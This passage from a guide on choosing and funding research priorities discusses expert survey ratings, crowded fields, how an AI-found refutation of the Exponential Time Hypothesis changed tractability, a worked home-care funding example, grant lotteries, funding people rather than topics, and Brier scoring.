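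The experts rated two statements about each topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement about importance was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The statement about tractability was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

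| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

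Multiplying the scores penalises a topic that is weak on either measure more than averaging would. But the order at the top is fragile, because only three experts rated the importance of the first topic. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its promise score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. Monitoring AI agents had nine ratings for each measure, so its score depends less on one person.

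O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers on the listed topics, and respondents chose which categories to rate. Respondents may have thought well of their own subjects, as specialists did in the Austrian Delphi survey, but the researchers could not check this because the survey was anonymous. They recommend treating the results as one piece of evidence among many.

The budget in the question also affects the ranking. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues think such work probably needs larger, multi-year programmes. A government with $200 million might therefore start with topics that a small charity should avoid. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly found that the most cost-effective priorities in AI security were shared resources and procedures, while the most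 important tended to need governments and large institutions, or deep technical research.

### When every funder follows the same list

A good list can become less useful as more funders adopt it. Suppose each project has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that ten projects all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so an eleventh raises the chance of a solution by only about two percentage points (0.11 × 0.2). On a problem with one existing project, a second would add 16 points (0.8 × 0.2). The less popular problem would be the better choice even if solving it were worth only a fifth as much.

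The projects are seldom independent, which usually makes crowding worse. If all ten teams use the same approach, an eleventh may fail for the same reason as the others. A team with a different approach could still be worth funding.

Some evidence suggests that research follows fashion. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, a 2026 paper on pollution, argues that scientists favour subjects that are easy to fund and publish, which leads to more work on the concerns of richer countries. In Japan's surveys, the rating for a sensor to detect infections rose sharply after the pandemic began. A shared belief can also concentrate work on one approach. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture in 2026, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that belief in the conjecture had probably limited people's progress, according to Scientific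 American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

These examples don't measure how much an extra grant achieves in a crowded field. Gracia's comparison of eight research funders doesn't either, because it measured whether the topics they funded grew.

Concentration can also be the right policy. If a problem needs an instrument that costs as much as six projects, five separate grants may achieve nothing, while ten grants pooled together could pay for the instrument and four teams to use it. Researchers in a larger field can check one another's results and train students. In the chip industry, concentrating on the same problems through a shared roadmap seems to have helped.

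A planner can often tell whether more funding would help with an open problem by asking the teams already working on it what is holding them back. If they are waiting for the same dataset or instrument, paying for it may help all of them. If they have what they need and keep trying similar ideas, the next grant will probably do more on another problem.

### How tractability can change in a month

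Researchers usually judge whether a problem is tractable by what people can do with existing methods, so a new method can overturn that judgement. In October 2026, this happened to several problems in theoretical computer science that most specialists had considered close to hopeless.

One of them concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. *n* switches have 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each extra switch doubles the number of combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double this minimum.

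Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too. A typical result had the form "if the hypothesis is true, nobody can find a much faster method for this problem", which gave people a reason to work on something else. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions, including a stronger version of the hypothesis, in the near future. He was arguably right, since it survived for another ten years, but a planner still relying on his judgement in 2026 would have been badly out of date.

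OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Refuting the hypothesis also refuted its stronger version. Earlier that month, Anthropic had refuted two similar assumptions with faster methods, which *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Williams, 2026) describes. One assumption was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the new one takes about *n*^1.9992.

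In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published a draft he had written about two years earlier on why he believed all three assumptions. He gave two reasons: many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and it was his own opinion. He wanted a theorem to support his belief but didn't have one. Decades of failure were evidence that the problems were hard for people, but much weaker evidence about what a new kind of solver could do.

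The refutation had different effects on related problems, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

| Research problem | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|
| Solving 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allowed | Solved |
| Finding groups in a network whose members all have links to one another, much faster than now | Open again, because the argument against it has lost its support |
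| Finding the shortest route through many cities | No faster method follows |
| Solving practical 3-SAT puzzles faster | No help from the new method |
| Explaining the proof to people | New and urgent |

The results in the second row have lost their support because they relied on the hypothesis, but they could still be true. A planner should treat those problems as undecided and ask which would be valuable to solve.

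The new method doesn't help in practice because it has an advantage only on impossibly large puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he expects no version of the method will ever beat the software people already use.

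Explaining the proof, however, quickly became a research problem. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo said OpenAI's first version was completely unreadable. He, Paturi and the computer scientist Ryan Williams helped prepare a clearer one. The team plans an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. As AI gets better at finding proofs, a mathematics funder may get more from paying people to understand them than from paying for another attempt at the same conjecture.

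But most open problems are still hard. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 of them on October 6, 2026, its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). That implies it tried more than 3,700. A planner with a list of 50 theoretical problems therefore can't assume that AI will solve most of them soon, or know which ones it will solve. Before committing to a five-year project on one of them, the planner can pay for a few attempts by the best available models, and repeat the test when much better models appear.

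## Combining the sources in one research portfolio and keeping score

Funders usually have to divide one budget among candidates that come from several kinds of source. They can do this with the methods described so far in eight steps:

1. State the decision, the budget and the deadline.
2. List candidates from several kinds of source, and ask people who never read trend reports.
3. Trace each claim to its origin and count the independent sources.
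4. Estimate technical maturity and adoption separately.
5. Correct the estimates using the record of similar forecasts.
6. Rate the problems for importance, tractability, neglectedness and timing.
7. Allocate the money in stages.
8. Write down what would change the plan, and check every year.

### Three candidates for home care

Suppose the regional health funder that chose home care has to divide $10 million by 1 March 2027. It wants research that will let care services look after more people with the same number of carers by 2035. The deadline limits the evidence the planners can use, since a survey due in June 2027 will come too late.

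The planners consult a hype cycle, a Delphi survey, price records and a list of emerging topics. They also ask 20 nurses and carers what takes up most of their time. Three invented candidates illustrate the rest of the procedure.

| | Care robot | Powered suit | Turning mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Helps people wash and dress | Supports a carer's back during lifting | Turns a person at night to prevent pressure sores |
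| Where the planners found it | At the peak of a hype cycle, and in four other reports | In the trough, with its price falling 12% a year | A nurse's suggestion; no list mentions it |
| Technical maturity | Prototype in a realistic test flat | Proven in warehouses, barely tested in homes | Laboratory model |
| Adoption in home care | None | 2% of care services | None |

All five reports on the robot give 2034 as the latest date it will go on sale. The planners check the footnotes and find that a consultancy and a ministry both took the date from the hype cycle, and that a magazine took it from the ministry. The fifth report was based on a separate estimate, from a survey of engineers. The planners therefore have two sources, the hype cycle and the survey, and both may have relied on the same manufacturers.

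The suit needs separate maturity estimates for warehouses and homes because a warehouse worker lifts boxes of known weight, while a carer lifts people who may move. Linden and Fenn note that some slow technologies become useful and affordable in niches while they are still in the trough. Warehouses could be such a niche, so the suit's success there is only modest evidence of how well it would work in homes.

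### Correcting the three estimates

For the suit, the planners start from the 40% recovery rate implied by The Economist's figures for technologies in the trough. They then adjust it for the falling price, using a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the technology will recover / chance of the evidence if it won't

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

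The planners assume that a steadily falling price is three times as likely for a technology that will recover as for one that won't. This ratio is a guess, because nobody has measured it. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A 40% chance is odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67.
2. Multiplying by 3 gives 2.
3. Converting back gives 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 technologies in the trough, 40 will recover. If prices fall steadily for 60% of those 40 and for 20% of the other 60, they fall for 24 technologies that recover and 12 that don't. So 24 of the 36 technologies with steadily falling prices recover, or 67%.

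If the ratio is only 1.5, the chance is 50%. If prices fall as often for technologies that fail as for those that recover, the chance stays at 40%. The planners could improve their guess at the ratio by taking technologies from the troughs of old charts and recording what happened to their prices before looking up which recovered. They shouldn't count rising sales as separate evidence if sales rose only because the price fell.

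The 67% is the chance that the suit recovers eventually, but the funder needs results by 2035. If the planners think three-quarters of recoveries would come by then, the chance of recovery in time is 50%.

For the robot, the planners start from the 38% in the correction table for forecasts up to ten years ahead, which already allows for one report. Suppose each further independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5. One such report raises the chance of a robot going on sale at about the predicted time to 48%. Counting all four further reports as independent would have raised it to 76%.

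The planners have no forecast about the mattress to correct, and its absence from the lists is only weak evidence against it. They judge its chance to be 20% because it has had so little testing.

The planners then rate the research problems. A working robot would be worth the most, but companies are already spending far more on it than the funder could. A grant may add more to research on the suit if its remaining manufacturers have little money for trials in homes. For the robot, the planners look for work that manufacturers have less reason to do, such as independent safety tests.

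### Small grants as options to continue

An early grant can be an option, which lets the funder continue a project without committing it to do so. Suppose the full mattress project costs $3 million, has a 20% chance of success, and would be worth $12 million to the region if it succeeded. Its expected value is $2.4 million, so paying for the full project now would lose $0.6 million on average.

A pilot costing $0.3 million changes the result. Suppose 90% of ideas that would eventually succeed pass the pilot, as do 20% of those that would fail:

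1. The chance of passing is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%.
2. The chance that the mattress passes and then succeeds is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, which is worth $2.16 million.
3. The expected cost is $0.3 million for the pilot and 34% of $3 million for the full project, or $1.32 million in total.
4. The expected gain is $0.84 million.

The funder gains only if it is willing to stop after a disappointing pilot. If it paid for the full project whatever the pilot found, it would lose $0.9 million on average.

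A 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues also supports funding many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. An objection on the science blog Nintil is that researchers propose what they expect funders to support, so if they fear an early stop, they may never propose work that takes ten years to show results. Staged funding therefore suits a mattress that a pilot can test in months better than it suits slow basic research. In either case, the funder should state how long each stage lasts and what test ends it before anyone applies.

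### Dividing the money

The planners divide the $10 million as follows.

| Item | Spend now | Hold back | When to release the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for care robots | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | A manufacturer offers a certified robot for use in homes |
| Powered suit | $1.0 million | $2.5 million | After six months, 60% of carers in a trial still use it every week, and it costs under $4,500 at the end of 2028 |
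| Turning mattress | $0.3 million | $3.0 million | In a pilot with 40 people, it causes no more skin damage than night visits by carers |
| Shared test home | $1.2 million | None | Not applicable |
| Unlisted ideas | None | $1.0 million | An open call in 2027 |

The suit now costs $5,000. If its price keeps falling by 12% a year, it will cost about $3,900 at the end of 2028, so the $4,500 limit allows for one year in which the price doesn't fall. Setting the limit now makes it harder for the suit's supporters to explain away a price that has stopped falling.

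The test home is a flat where researchers can measure falls and strain on carers' backs. It is useful whether robots, suits or neither become common. Suppose it would be worth $3 million in every case, while the same money spent on robot software would be worth $8 million if robots did much of the work by 2035 and nothing otherwise. The planners give that a 25% chance, well below the 48% chance they give to a robot going on sale, because care services would still have to buy it. The software is then worth $2 million on average, less than the test home. If the chance were above 37.5%, the software would be the better choice, even though it is useful in only one of these futures.

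The reserve is for ideas that trend sources miss, as Gartner's charts missed virtualisation software. Its 10% size is a judgement, because there is no good evidence on how large it should be. The planners need a rule against spending the reserve on topics already on their lists, or popular topics will probably absorb it. They can later compare its results with those of the listed topics and change its size.

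### Drawing lots

The funder could award some of the money by lottery. Lotteries make the most sense where reviewers can't reliably tell the proposals apart. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study of 2,705 applications that simulated drawing different reviewers. The study found that 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out.

Reviewers' scores may also be poor predictors of later success. In a study of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood grants, the scores were barely better than guessing at identifying grants that led to a highly cited paper (0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing). But the study covered only funded projects, so the reviewers may still have been good at rejecting the worst applications.

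The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, began combining review with a lottery in 2017. The foundation reports that 119 of 594 applications reached the jury in the first round. The jury approved 17 directly and entered 85 in the draw. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that projects chosen by the jury and by lot later had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers. The jury had already removed the proposals it considered unfundable, so this result supports a lottery only among good proposals.

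Lotteries can also change who applies. In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began choosing by lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) says that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage now receive 17% of awards, up from 11%. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. Unless the number of grants also rose, each applicant's chance nearly halved, and more people spent time on applications that failed. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research will turn out.

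A German foundation for innovation in university teaching avoids much of this wasted work by drawing lots before peer review. In its 2024 round, 6,033 people sent a short summary (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). The foundation drew 500 of them by lot, invited full proposals, and funded 152 after review. Luebber and colleagues estimate that applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million, 68% less than if everyone interested had sent a full proposal.

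Women's share of the grants rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2024. But the foundation had previously considered applications in order of arrival, so the change doesn't show how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review. Applicants were almost evenly split between the lottery and a conventional process, but most thought the conventional one was fairer.

The main objection to lotteries is that they discard information. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a funder shouldn't support one proposal while rejecting a clearly better one, but a draw among all proposals above a threshold can do this.

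Wang's own test also favours using the scores. Wang applied different selection rules to 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average scores were cited more than those chosen by lottery. They were also cited more than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually keen, a rule that imitates a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. When each rule chose a number equal to 10% of that year's accepted papers, those with the best averages ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than the golden-ticket choices. The golden-ticket rule did about as well as a lottery.

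This is indirect evidence about grants. Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and citations are an imperfect measure of value. The golden tickets were also simulated from scores, and a reviewer with one real ticket might use it more carefully. Wang drew lots among all the rejected papers, while most funders remove weak applications before drawing lots.

The health funder could split its $1 million reserve into ten grants of $100,000. A panel would reject unsafe or unworkable ideas and fund any that were clearly the best. It would draw lots only among ideas it couldn't rank.

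### Funding people instead of topics

Funders can also choose researchers and let them decide what to study. Funders then don't need to forecast which topics will matter, but they must predict which people will do good work. The best-known evidence concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports selected scientists for years and tolerates early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI scientists with others who had won early-career prizes and held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

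HHMI funding led to an estimated 39% more papers and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%, after adjusting for earlier differences. The HHMI scientists also had more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before the award. One would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists took greater risks.

The adjustment is hard to trust, because HHMI picks people who are already exceptional. MIT News reported that HHMI scientists produced twice as many papers in the top 5% as the prize winners. By Nintil's count, the ratio was already 1.76 before HHMI funded them and 2.05 by the end of their careers, so most of the difference existed before the funding. The study also covers only 73 HHMI scientists, appointed in the 1990s, and can't show what would happen if a funder supported thousands of less exceptional people this way.

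UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) lists a University of Sussex project on whether to fund people or projects, which may provide better evidence. For now, funding people seems best when nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like. The health funder needs usable equipment by 2035, so it has more reason to fund specific projects.

### Calculating a Brier score

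Planners can test their judgement only if their forecasts have dates, probabilities and clearly defined outcomes. They should also record who will judge whether each outcome occurred, and from what evidence.

The Brier score measures the error in a set of probabilities:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the health funder's first four forecasts turn out like this.

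| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certified care robot is on sale by the end of 2028 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The suit costs under $4,500 at the end of 2028 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 60% of carers still use the suit after six months | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The mattress passes its pilot | 34% | Yes | 0.44 |

The errors add up to 1.01, so the Brier score is 0.25. The planners did no better than if they had said 50% every time. They did slightly better than someone who always says 38%, which gives a score of 0.26. They should choose the baseline in advance so that they can't pick a flattering one later. Four forecasts are also far too few to show whether the planners have any skill.

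Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has a much longer record. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that its staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants and scored 743 of them as true or false. The Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every event a 50% probability. Their probabilities were mostly well calibrated but did not separate likely events from unlikely ones very well. Prieto notes that staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a prediction.

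The people who made the predictions usually scored them too, which may have made the results look better. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and if staff tend to put off recording disappointing results, the true score could be worse.

According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), the charity recommender gave a 60% chance that a water-treatment programme would meet a cost-effectiveness target by April 2023. It couldn't score the forecast when the date came because it hadn't updated its analysis. A forecast that depends on the planner's own future analysis should therefore come with staff time to do that analysis. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines.

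GiveWell now reviews its forecasts every year and re-examines past grants. It reported in 2026 that one programme was about twice as cost-effective as expected, because it reached twice as many children at half the cost per child. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen says this shows that estimates at the time of a grant are "pretty noisy". Such reviews can reveal errors in the estimated size of a benefit, which a yes-or-no forecast would miss.

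At its yearly review, the health funder should score every forecast that has come due, check whether the conditions for releasing money have been met, and look for important developments that its lists missed. It should also track the proposals it rejected. If those that other funders support do as well as the ones it chose, its selection process is adding little. Gracia writes down in advance what each possible test result would mean, including failure, and the funder could do the same for this comparison.

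### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting five copies of one forecast as five sources | The reports share a date, a number or an unusual phrase | Find the original and count it once |
| Treating the trough as a promise of recovery | Progress reports mention the hype cycle but no sales or test results | Start from the recovery rate and require new evidence |
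| Running pilots that never stop a project | Every project reaches the next stage | Have someone outside the project judge the results |
| Changing the test after seeing the result | The final report uses a different measure from the plan | Keep a dated copy of the original test |
| Scoring only the forecasts that went well | Many forecasts are overdue | Publish the number of unscored forecasts with the Brier score |
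| Choosing a topic first and finding a trend later | The same proposal cites a new trend each year | Ask what evidence would have led to its rejection |

None of these signs proves a failure. For example, all the projects may pass their pilots because they are good, but if that happens for several years, the pilots are probably too easy.

### Two programmes that evaluators have examined

Few foresight programmes have been formally evaluated, according to Harper's review for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Harper found some support for using foresight to set priorities and build agreement, but limited evidence that it affects innovation.

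Britain's Foresight programme is one of the exceptions. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) examined eight of the programme's projects through surveys, 50 interviews, and searches of websites and the press. Only two, on flooding and obesity, had major effects in most sectors. The flooding project helped shape the government's strategy, and civil servants said it partly influenced a decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year.

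Some projects also led to research funding. Three research councils called for proposals after a project on cognitive systems, which brought together brain science and computing. The transport department put about £1.6 million into a joint research programme after a project on transport. But a project on the electromagnetic spectrum had little clear effect. Many government departments had cited a project on brain science and drugs, but interviewees struggled to name any specific result of it.

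The two most influential projects finished just before the government published major strategies on their subjects. Dunleavy and colleagues also found that projects worked better when they began with precise questions. When the questions were vague, the teams commissioned scientific reviews that they couldn't combine. A funder can copy both practices cheaply by finding out when the next budget decision is due and writing a precise question before hiring experts.

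The programme itself commissioned this evaluation, and many interviewees had worked on the projects. One researcher said the transport department had used the project's scenarios in its planning, but the evaluators found nobody there who could confirm it. The study measured influence, so it can't show whether the money went to better research than it would have otherwise.

Foresight had a more direct role in a joint programme of European and Russian research funders. For their first call for proposals, in 2011, the funders agreed on topics by email. For the next, in 2014, they used a Delphi survey and expert workshops. *Evaluating foresight in transnational research programming* (Haegeman, Spiesberger and Könnölä, 2017) compared the two calls for science projects.

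| | Topics agreed by email | Topics from foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Funding partners | 18 | 21 |
| Countries | 11 | 14 |
| Budget | €7 million | €13.5 million |
| Projects funded | 31 | 45 |
| Success rate | 17% | 24% |

There were about 180 proposals both times, so the larger budget is enough to explain the higher success rate. Foresight may have helped raise that budget, since another Russian funder joined partly because the group had chosen its topics openly. That is a real benefit, but it comes from agreement among funders and would be just as large if the new topics were no better than the old ones.

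Haegeman and colleagues had all helped design or run the foresight exercise, and the ten people they interviewed had taken part in it. They also wrote too early to judge the resulting research. To test whether foresight had chosen better topics, the funders could have reserved part of the 2014 budget for topics chosen by email, as before, and compared the results of both groups of projects several years later.
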